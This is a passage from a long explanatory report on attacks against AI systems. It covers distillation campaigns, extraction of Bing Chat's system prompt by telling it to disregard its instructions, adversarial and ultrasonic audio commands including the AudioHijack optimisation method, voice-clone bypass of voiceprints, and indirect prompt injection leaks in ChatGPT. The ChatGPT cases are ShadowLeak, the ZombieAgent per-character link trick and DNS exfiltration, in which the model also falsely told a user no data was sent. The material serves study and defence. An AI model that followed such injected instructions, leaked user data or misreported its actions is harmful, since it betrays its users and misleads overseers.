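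The student learns the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of question the developer asked. It may learn little about anything else, and a small student can't absorb everything a large teacher does. The developer also chooses which replies to keep, so a student can learn to write code like the teacher without learning to refuse requests like it. Whoever owns the copy can look inside it and use it to compute attacks that may also work on the original.

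Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps someone training a student model on the output, because 2,000 tokens of working show the student how to reach an answer, while "42" alone gives it only a token or two to learn from. Providers therefore often hide the full reasoning, and much of the copying alleged in 2026 aimed to expose it.

A useful set of examples can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 bilingual examples for training Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model. They did this openly and published a paper about it.

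A provider can recognise distillation only by looking across many messages, since the same request for code could come from a programmer or a training pipeline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its extraction requests with ordinary ones. Its prompts still stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on a few skills.

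### The campaigns alleged since 2025

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may have trained on OpenAI's data without permission. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as describing "third-party routers" that evade access restrictions, and pipelines that clean the collected data before training on it. That month, Google said one campaign had sent its Gemini models more than 100,000 prompts aimed at their hidden reasoning.

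Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, it also accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Its September threat report named at least seven companies, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for four of them.

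| Date of claim | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million (May to July) |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million (May to July) |
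| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts should not be added together. In the first, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which many office workers would exceed. The second peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. Anthropic attributed all of that traffic to one coordinated effort because the accounts used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

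Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude in ten days, showed them Claude's replies as Kimi's, and trained on the results. This is especially hard to detect because the questions are those ordinary people ask. Forwarding requests also sent private material to Anthropic's servers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* mentions that working credentials for a Russian government database arrived through DeepSeek. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

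SenseTime, another of the seven, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. A buyer doesn't need a Claude account, so Anthropic can't stop it by suspending one.

### Replies, evidence and the position in late 2026

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a rebuttal titled *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Critics elsewhere have pointed out that the accusers also trained on other people's work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, and Anthropic argues that its use was fair.

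Outsiders can't check the counts because they come from Anthropic's logs, which contain other people's conversations. A model calling itself Claude doesn't prove that it was copied from Claude, since it could have learned to say so from the many chatbot-written texts on the web.

The US government has backed the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six firms and described distillation as the core of their AI strategy. The dates printed in the advisory cannot all be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy.

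The best independent evidence is the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in The Straits Times. It shows that researchers and companies in China, including Alibaba, have trained models on the output of American ones, and that the practice has spread from universities to industry. It doesn't confirm the fake accounts or the millions of exchanges, or settle how much the copying matters. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

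As of November 2026, distillation itself was not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that US export controls did not cover it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

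### What the defences cost honest users

Withholding scores works well against the attack on the last layer. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack becomes ten times as expensive if the API blocks requests that both set a bias and ask for probabilities. But developers use the bias setting for legitimate purposes, such as forcing output into a fixed format, and some of them need probabilities in the same request. Adding random noise to the scores also protects the layer, but makes the scores less accurate for everyone.

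The equivalent in a chat product is to hide the model's reasoning, but then users can't check how it reached an answer. Hiding the reasoning also hasn't stopped determined copiers. Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators prompted Claude to write its reasoning into the visible reply. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move hidden reasoning from one model to another.

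How well a rate limit works depends on how many accounts the attacker has. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day, 25,000 accounts could still have completed the campaign described in Anthropic's June letter in 12 days. The operation in the September report would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of about 3,500 to make 3 million exchanges a day. The same cap would also stop a programmer whose coding tool sends several hundred requests in an afternoon.

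Providers can make accounts harder to get by asking for identity documents or a verified payment card. Honest users then give up some privacy, and those without the right documents lose access. Resellers weaken these checks by passing many customers through accounts that look legitimate. The American agencies also advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, although a company that has just bought a subscription may do the same.

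The agencies' advice to "subtly alter" replies to suspected distillers is more troubling. It is meant to make the copied data less valuable, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get a worse answer without knowing it. According to the advisory, distillers have quality-evaluation systems that detect such countermeasures. Ordinary users have no such systems, so the measure may harm wrongly suspected customers more than distillers.

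Providers can use a watermark to try to prove copying afterwards. The provider secretly divides the vocabulary in half for each position in a reply and nudges the model towards one half. A student model trained on enough of these replies can inherit the preference. If it picks the favoured half 52 per cent of the time, a sample of 10,000 tokens will contain about 5,200 from that half instead of the 5,000 expected by chance, a difference of four standard deviations if the tokens are independent. The watermark slightly distorts the wording, and code or short factual answers allow few word choices in which to embed it. Rewriting the replies before training weakens the watermark, and outsiders can confirm a match only if the provider lets them use the secret division.

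### Asking for the system prompt

A product's instructions are much easier to copy than its model. Microsoft opened Bing Chat to its first users on 7 February 2023, and within days Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its system prompt by telling it to disregard its instructions and then asking what they said. The prompt included the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text by posing as an OpenAI developer. Because a chatbot can invent plausible rules, the similarity between the two texts was useful evidence that the rules were genuine, which Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge.

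Microsoft could block those two requests, but the weakness would remain because the model needs the system prompt in its context to follow it. The prompt can therefore influence every token of every reply. An instruction to keep the prompt confidential is only more text in that context, so it makes disclosure less likely but doesn't rule it out. As with training text, a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a translation or a summary.

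Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret in a chatbot's prompt. Suppose a shop puts a four-digit staff discount code there. A customer can ask whether the code is above 5,000, then whether it is above 2,500 or 7,500, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. If the chatbot answers truthfully, the customer will have the code after at most 14 questions. The chatbot may refuse or get some answers wrong, but the customer can ask again.

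The shop can avoid this by leaving the code out of the prompt and having an ordinary program check what the customer enters. The shop can't hide the chatbot's rules as completely, because anyone can infer many of them from what the chatbot agrees to do. Trying to hide them can also leave honest users with an evasive answer when they ask why the chatbot turned down a request. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps.

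## Sounds that give orders to voice assistants

An attacker who has a copy of a model can use it to compute inputs that make the original misbehave. For a voice assistant, those inputs are sounds, which researchers have been making for a decade. Early ones made a speech recogniser transcribe the wrong words. Recent ones can make an assistant search the web, download a file or send an email when its user asked for something else.

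### From garbled speech to hidden phrases

A speech recogniser usually first reduces sound to a compact set of features, such as the energy in each band of frequencies. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) rebuilt spoken commands from such features alone. The rebuilt commands kept the information the recogniser used but lost much of what people need to follow speech. A phone recognised the garbled version of Google's wake phrase 95 per cent of the time. Listeners could still hear a strange noise, but only 22 per cent of them could make out the phrase.

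Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed most of the noise. They had full access to DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla, and chose the phrase they wanted it to output. They calculated how changing each sample in a recording affected the loss on that phrase, then adjusted the samples to reduce the loss, without changing the model's parameters. This worked on every recording they tried, and by their measure the altered versions were over 99.9 per cent similar to the originals. However, the attack failed when the recording was played through a loudspeaker, because the file had to reach the recogniser intact.

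The Horst Görtz Institute's *Secret messages for Alexa and Co* describes another way to hide commands in audio. For a few milliseconds after a loud sound, people can't hear quieter ones at the same frequency. MP3 files save space by leaving out those quieter sounds, and the researchers put commands in their place. They tested the method on Kaldi, another open recogniser. Later work found that simple filtering removes commands hidden this way.

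Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that attacks like these often depended heavily on white-box knowledge of one particular model. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) avoided this by sending queries to a commercial recogniser and training a rough imitation of it on the answers. They then computed their sounds using the imitation together with an unrelated open model. They hid the commands in songs and played them through a loudspeaker, and the commands worked on devices including Google Home and Amazon Echo.

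### Commands too high to hear

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) often appears in the same lists, but it exploits a flaw in microphones and would work if nobody had ever trained a speech recogniser. The attacker takes a spoken command x(t) and uses it to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f, above the range of human hearing:

s(t) = [1 + m × x(t)] × cos(2πft)

Here m sets how strongly the command varies the tone. A perfect microphone would pass this signal on unchanged, and the recogniser would find nothing in the range of speech. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, so their output also contains a small multiple of s². Squaring the formula and keeping only the low frequencies gives

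½ + m × x(t) + ½ × m² × x(t)²

The middle term is the original command. The microphone has turned inaudible ultrasound back into ordinary speech. The recogniser transcribes that speech correctly, so more training won't fix the problem. The fix is a microphone that suppresses ultrasound, or software that detects traces of the conversion.

A related attack, NUIT, uses near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers. The University of Texas at San Antonio warned that a malicious YouTube video could send commands to the microphone of the device playing it, or from a laptop to a nearby smart speaker.

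### From a wrong transcript to a wrong action

In a chained pipeline, an attack on the recogniser produces a wrong transcript. The transcript does harm only if it matches something the assistant can do, and the developer can inspect it before the assistant acts on it. *Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have nevertheless been moving away from this design because each stage adds delay and passes its errors to the next, and because a transcript discards tone of voice and overlapping speech. An audio-language model can keep this information, but its decisions are harder to inspect, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools.

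An attacker can target an audio-language model's reply or tool request directly, without first causing a false transcript. The same audio can also contain both an instruction and material to analyse, as when someone asks "what's this song?" over a playing radio, and the model processes both with the same function. The same weakness lets a model mistake a line of text in an email for an instruction, but people can't check audio by reading it.

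### How AudioHijack works

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested how well such an attack works when the attacker has altered a recording beforehand but can't see or change the user's request. The user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music. The recording might come from a website, another participant in an online call, or a chat message that an agent opens by itself.

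AudioHijack is a method that alters a recording until the model begins its reply with words the attacker has chosen. The researchers also considered two other approaches. They could mix a spoken command into the recording, but people would hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. They could also make the recording's internal representation match that of a written command, but models represent sound and text too differently for this to work reliably.

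Those first words then become part of the context for the rest of the reply. If a reply has already agreed to download a certain file, the likeliest continuation is a request to the download tool, and the product then carries it out. The attacker therefore looks for a recording x̂ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

average over requests c of [ −log p(r | x̂, c) ] + α × D + β × A

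The first term is the pre-training loss computed on the chosen reply r, but the attacker adjusts the sound rather than the model's parameters. D measures how different the recording sounds from a harmless one, A measures how much the model favours the user's request over the recording, and α and β are the weights on D and A.

A recording computed for one request may depend on that request's exact wording. Averaging over requests lets the attack work on words the attacker has never seen, so the researchers used 100 sample requests for each target and tested the result on 100 different ones, both typed and spoken.

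For every token it generates, a language model assigns attention weights to all the earlier tokens, which determine how much each contributes. When an attack failed on an unfamiliar request, most of the weight had gone to the user's words. AudioHijack therefore includes a term, A, that adds a penalty whenever the weight on the recording falls below a set level, to shift influence from the user's request to the recording.

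Chen and colleagues measured what each technique contributed on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings computed for a single request caused the intended behaviour in 18 to 65 per cent of trials with other requests. Recordings computed over many requests did so in more than 77 per cent. The attention penalty raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for single-request recordings but by at most 14 for many-request recordings, so using a variety of requests contributed most to making the recordings work with other requests.

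### Making the change sound like a room

Adding a small disturbance to every sample, as in the earlier one-second example, tends to produce a faint electronic hiss. AudioHijack uses echoes instead. A room adds many delayed, quieter copies to a sound, and a computer can imitate this with an operation called convolution. The attack starts from the measured echo of a real room and adjusts it slightly for each fraction of a second of the recording. The term D penalises any departure from the real room's echo. Because the alteration consists of copies of the recording, it gets louder and quieter with the recording, and it is hardest to hear in music that already has plenty of echo.

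On speech, the recording was about 850 times as powerful as the alteration, compared with about 160 times for the better of two methods that add a disturbance directly. But the researchers measured the alteration against a version of the recording with ordinary echo already added, so the full difference from the original is larger. A listener who has never heard the original can't make that comparison, though.

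The claim that people can't notice the change rests on calculated measures of sound quality and on samples that the researchers put online. The experiments involved no human listeners. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* called the sounds "completely undetectable to the human ear", which goes further than the evidence. The recording is audible and the echo may be too, but the attacker hopes that nobody will find an echo suspicious.

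### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open audio-language models, trying to make the models claim that they couldn't process the audio, refuse a harmless request, state falsehoods, pass on a phishing link, take on a different persona, or misuse a tool. They report average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent on requests they hadn't used to compute the attack.

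Both ends of that range come from the tool tests, which covered only the three models able to use tools. The 96 per cent was for a web search, and the 79 per cent was for a two-step task in which the model had to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini lowered that average because it often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email, though nobody had added this behaviour as a defence against malicious audio. It completed the task in 59 per cent of trials.

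SpeechGPT, an older model, was much harder to attack, misbehaving in only 15 to 42 per cent of trials, depending on the behaviour. Like some of the others, it first converts sound into tokens from a fixed list. Its list has only 1,000 entries, while two comparable models have over 16,300. Small changes to the sound often leave a coarse token the same, so an attacker has less influence over the model's input. The loss of detail presumably also makes the model worse at understanding speech, so few developers would choose it as a defence.

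The attack was less effective on longer recordings but still worked. In 97 per cent of trials, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Gemma-3n, a small Google model, output a false message that it could not process the audio. For a ten-minute clip the rate fell to 58 per cent, but altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised it to 89 per cent. Computing one altered recording took half an hour to two hours on two graphics processors.

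### The agents from Microsoft and Mistral

The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft Azure and two by Mistral. The table gives the percentage of trials that produced the intended behaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to process audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
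| Refusing a request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Stating falsehoods | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Changing persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misusing a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The induced actions included sensitive web searches, downloads from an address the attacker chose and emails containing the user's information. Success rates for these actions were below the headline range, even though the researchers favoured the attacker by selecting, for each behaviour, 50 recordings that had already worked on a model on their own computers. They also wrote the tool definitions themselves and used placeholder addresses, so no customer's assistant was involved.

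In the first two columns, the attacker has nearly the same model as the target, since Microsoft and Mistral publish close relatives of the models they host. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as the model used to compute the attack but a different and much larger language model. The attack succeeded less often there for nearly every behaviour, and the drop was largest for the phishing link, where one wrong character makes the link useless. Chen and colleagues say that attacks still do not transfer well enough between families of models. They did not attack the voice modes of ChatGPT or Gemini, whose parameters are secret, and their results give no reason to think the method would work there as it stands.

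Chen and colleagues argue that AudioHijack is more than the 2018 attack applied to a larger model. Older adversarial audio had to push a recogniser or classifier from one answer to another, whereas AudioHijack must steer an open-ended reply that leads to further behaviour. The older attacker also controlled the whole input. An attacker using AudioHijack can't control the request, the system prompt or any earlier conversation, so the attack is sensitive to words the attacker can't foresee, and there is less room to alter the sound without anyone noticing.

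The point about control is convincing, since recordings computed for one request did so badly on others. The point about open-ended replies is weaker, because Carlini and Wagner could already make a recogniser write any phrase they liked, and AudioHijack uses the same basic procedure of adjusting samples to lower the loss on a chosen text. The biggest change is in the effects the text can have once the model has produced it.

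### Playing the sound through the air

Chen and colleagues fed every recording to the models as a file. Futurism's coverage opened with a podcast taking over a phone while playing in the background, but the experiments don't cover that case. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would each alter the waveform, and the room would add real echoes to the computed ones. The attack might still work, as the one in *Devil's Whisper* did, but that would need testing.

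Attackers can also use cruder means to send orders through the air as sound. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised spoken commands and played them while the user was talking. They needed no access to the model. Some commands used ultrasound, some were distorted until they resembled noise, and others were spoken in a foreign language, in a dialect or at an unusual speed. Each command began with a phrase resembling a system notice, to make the model more likely to treat it as a new task.

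The team first mixed the sounds digitally and tested 11 models with simulated tools. On average, the models followed the attacker's command in 49 per cent of trials. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69 per cent and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 27 per cent. Flash-Lite was hardly safer in practice, because it carried out only 42 per cent of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that are better at picking speech out of noise also seem more likely to pick up a hidden command.

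DolphinAttack averaged 82 per cent, the highest of any method. The digital test could only simulate the microphone's part in the attack, but the result adds to the 2017 findings by showing a failure in the model as well. After the microphone lets the command in, the model follows commands from a second voice that interrupts the user. A better microphone would not protect the model from commands disguised in audible sound.

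The team also played the mixed sounds to a real device through a loudspeaker. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69 per cent with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28 per cent with it at a right angle. At two to five metres, foreign-language commands worked in ten of twelve combinations of model and distance, but twelve combinations are too few to give a reliable rate.

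Liu and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers from their own laboratory to talk to a phone with the Chinese assistant Doubao, without telling them when an attack would come. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Sounds distorted into pulses worked well but were easy to notice. Volunteers often noticed a voice disguised by dialect or similar means but did not understand the command. In one demonstration, the phone shared its user's live location and sent the link to the attacker by text message.

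The ultrasonic version required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker near the victim. Users might also become suspicious when the assistant ignores them. In the digital tests, the models correctly carried out the user's own request in 76 per cent of trials without an attack and in 25 per cent with one.

### Warnings, filters and a look inside the model

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model in its prompt about malicious audio and giving it examples lowered the attack's success by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours. When they asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request, it flagged 28 per cent of the attacks and 4 per cent of harmless replies. A refusal or a claim that the audio is empty looks like an ordinary answer, so this check had little to detect.

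Defences that disturb the sound and check whether the output changes did no better. Filtering, resampling and similar operations, which an earlier tool had used to detect attacks on speech recognisers, separated recordings altered by an attacker from clean ones only slightly better than chance. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, but at the setting where the rates of false alarms and missed attacks were equal, both were still between 21 and 36 per cent.

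AudioHijack shifts the model's attention towards the recording, and the best detector was a simple classifier that spotted this shift in the attention weights. It caught 93 per cent of altered recordings, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. An attacker who knows about the detector can make the shift smaller. This reduced the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, while the share of attacks caught fell to 69 per cent.

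As with the membership test on voices, false alarms would far outnumber real detections when few recordings are malicious. Assuming the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, a service in which one recording in 10,000 is malicious would get about 190 false alarms for each attack. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model couldn't install it.

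Liu and colleagues instead used a defence that leaves the model unchanged. It separates the sound into two tracks, checks whether they come from different speakers, and blocks the input if the second track contains something like a command. The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, for some of their disguises.

| Disguise | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound (DolphinAttack) | 82 | 34 |
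| Pulses | 76 | 25 |
| Foreign language | 72 | 29 |
| Dialect | 56 | 19 |
| Changed speed | 42 | 20 |

The defence still let through a third of the ultrasonic commands. It rarely blocked harmless requests made on a bus or in a park, but it blocked 14 per cent of those made in a cafeteria and 35 per cent of those made in a meeting room, where other people's speech looked like an attack. It would probably miss AudioHijack altogether, because an altered echo contains no second speaker.

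Asking the user to confirm an action avoids the need to detect the attack, as Voxtral-Mini's behaviour showed by accident. An ordinary program should ask for the confirmation, because a model that has been steered into sending an email could also be steered into skipping the question. Users will tire of confirming every search, so the check is easiest to justify for actions such as payments, messages and downloads. It doesn't protect against attacks that make the assistant say something false or refuse a request.

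Chen and colleagues reported their attack to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Microsoft thanked them and said that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", while real applications can add further layers of protection. That describes the experiment fairly, but developers who build on the model would have to add those layers themselves, and Microsoft announced no fix in its statement. Mistral didn't respond to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but don't say that either team has confirmed or fixed anything.

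### Cloned voices and voice identification

It might seem that an assistant could simply obey its owner's voice and nobody else's. Voice identification does this with another learned model, which turns a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Recordings of the same person should give similar embeddings. The system accepts a caller if

similarity(e_call, e_stored) > τ

where e_stored comes from an earlier recording of the customer and τ is a threshold. With a low threshold the system lets strangers in, and with a high one it turns away customers who have a cold. A good synthetic copy of someone's voice produces a similar embedding for the same reason that it sounds right to a friend, so the attacker doesn't have to find any odd corner of the model.

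In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used an AI copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, as he described in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. He made the copy with a commercial service from about five minutes of his speech. The bank's automated line asked for his date of birth and then for a set phrase, which he played from his computer. Some earlier attempts had failed, but this one gave him access to his balance and a list of recent transactions. Lloyds replied that voice identification was still more secure than older methods that rely on what a customer knows.

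One reporter's test on one account doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds, and he already knew the date of birth. But copying a voice has become easier since, and a customer whose voice is on the internet can't change it as they would a password. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had fully defeated voiceprints and that some financial institutions were still accepting them. In 2026 Liu and colleagues also decided against relying on stored voiceprints, partly because these can be fooled by imitation. They admit that a high-quality clone of the user's voice could also weaken the speaker comparison in their own defence.

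## Hidden instructions in the mail and web pages that ChatGPT reads

An attacker can give an assistant instructions by putting them in an email that the assistant reads while working for someone else. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page its user had open in the browser. The researchers hid instructions in the code of their own test pages, where a person viewing the page would not see them, and Bing Chat followed them. In one test, it tried to persuade the user to reveal their real name.

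In 2023 such a chatbot could do little more than reply to users. Companies have since connected their assistants to mailboxes, calendars and shared files, so a successful injection can now send private information out of an account. ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented example. Between June 2025 and October 2026, outside researchers repeatedly found ways to make it leak data. OpenAI fixed each flaw, but the researchers twice bypassed a protection it had added specifically to prevent such leaks.

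### Why databases have a cure and language models do not

Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, in which a database runs typed text as a command, with parameterised queries. Suppose a shop's website looks up an order by the customer's name. The program first sends the command with an empty slot where the name will go. The database works out which operation to perform on which table, and the name goes into the slot only as a value. Whatever the name contains,

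operation(command, name) = operation(command)

so the name can change which orders come back but not what the database does with them. The guarantee covers names that nobody thought to test. Programmers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries, but those who use them everywhere have closed this hole.

A language model has no such step to settle its task before the data arrives. For each token of its reply it computes

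p_θ(next token | system prompt, request, email)

and any word of the email can change any of those probabilities. Developers put markers around outside content and train the model to disregard instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in emails like the training examples, but it guarantees nothing about an email that an attacker has written to be different.

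Developers can't require the assistant's reply to be independent of the email, because a summary has to depend on it. They want the email to affect what the assistant reports but not which actions it takes. However, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's email requests, the email's contents become legitimate instructions. With a database, by contrast, the programmer decides in advance which part of a query is data.

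### ShadowLeak: one email to Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one email could make Deep Research leak data from a connected account. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but OpenAI acknowledged the flaw.

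The attacker controlled only one of the emails the agent read. It looked like routine office business, and its instructions could be hidden in white text on a white background. The user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email and a genuine one from the personnel department. Following the attacker's instructions, it took the employee's name and address from the genuine email and opened a URL that contained them. The attacker owned the server at that URL and could read the details from the request. The user saw no warning and did not approve any of these steps.

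Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused a plain request to send personal details, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. Sometimes it searched for information about the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers used the reasoning that the model displayed to help them overcome these obstacles one at a time. Their final email claimed official authority, warned that the report would be deficient without the lookup, and falsely presented a standard text encoding as a security measure. The agent then put the encoded personal details into a web address, which it would not do with readable ones. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests but does not give the number of tests.

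The researchers kept rewording a request until it fell outside what the safety training had covered. They needed neither gradients nor access to the model's parameters.

The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's computers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it. Radware also found no effective limit on which addresses the agent could open. It tested only Gmail, but argues that the same method would work through other connected services, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware describes only its own tests and mentions no real victims.

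### ZombieAgent: leaking data without changing a link

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering links. The agent could open an address it found but could not add anything to the end, which blocked the method that ShadowLeak had used. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way round this that the company found in September 2025. The attacker's email contains a ready-made link for every letter and digit, and the injected instructions tell ChatGPT to open the links that spell out the secret. ChatGPT opens each link unchanged, and the attacker's server reconstructs the text from the links opened.

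Choosing one link out of N conveys

log₂ N

bits of information. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space there are 37 links, so each visit carries about 5.2 bits. Two links would be enough, at one bit per visit, and a name would merely take longer to send. So a rule against editing links can slow the leak down, but information will still get out as long as the secret affects which of the attacker's links the agent opens. To keep the characters in order, the researchers made separate links for each position, which comes to 360 links for a block of ten letters or digits.

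The attack only required the user to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. It could take data from connected accounts, earlier chats and ChatGPT's stored memories. In one variation, the agent also sent email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which could then email the same hidden instructions to those people. Another variation used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they remained after the conversation ended.

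OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after Radware's report. The company limited which links from emails the agent may open, according to *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. This rule is better because the trick fails if the attacker's server receives no visits. Radware made the method public only after the fix, on 8 January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports. Again, there are no reports of real victims.

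### A way out through domain names

The next leak used domain name lookups instead of web links. ChatGPT can write and run small programs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows that the isolation was incomplete, because programs in the container could still look up domain names even though ordinary connections failed.

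The Domain Name System, or DNS, turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. If the nearest server doesn't have the address, it queries the server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that server sees every name looked up under the domain, including names that don't exist. A program can therefore send text out by putting pieces of it in the names it looks up. The answers can carry text back in, and Check Point used them to send commands to the container and control it remotely.

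The attacker needed the user to paste in a prompt, perhaps one that promised free premium features, or to open a custom GPT. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions and files. Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results that included a patient's name, and described some symptoms. The custom GPT gave a medical assessment and sent it, along with the name, to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

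A custom GPT normally has to show the user what data it will send to an outside service and where. Sending data through DNS lookups skipped that step. According to Check Point Research, the model also operated as if its container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as a data transfer it should resist.

OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the problem maliciously.

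The user had pasted the prompt, or the builder of the custom GPT had written it, so it arrived where instructions belong. A perfect boundary between instructions and data would have stopped ShadowLeak but not this attack, which was not strictly indirect prompt injection.

ETN's Finnish report *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* describes another hidden channel that the company found between different users' containers. The containers shared an internal service for software packages, and a program in one account could write notes in its records that a program in another account could read. In a test, an attacker used this to pass a hidden task to a victim's session, which fetched information from the victim's Gmail account and returned it the same way. The only sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had communicated with Gmail. OpenAI has since taken the service out of use.

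### Lockdown Mode and the popup that escaped it

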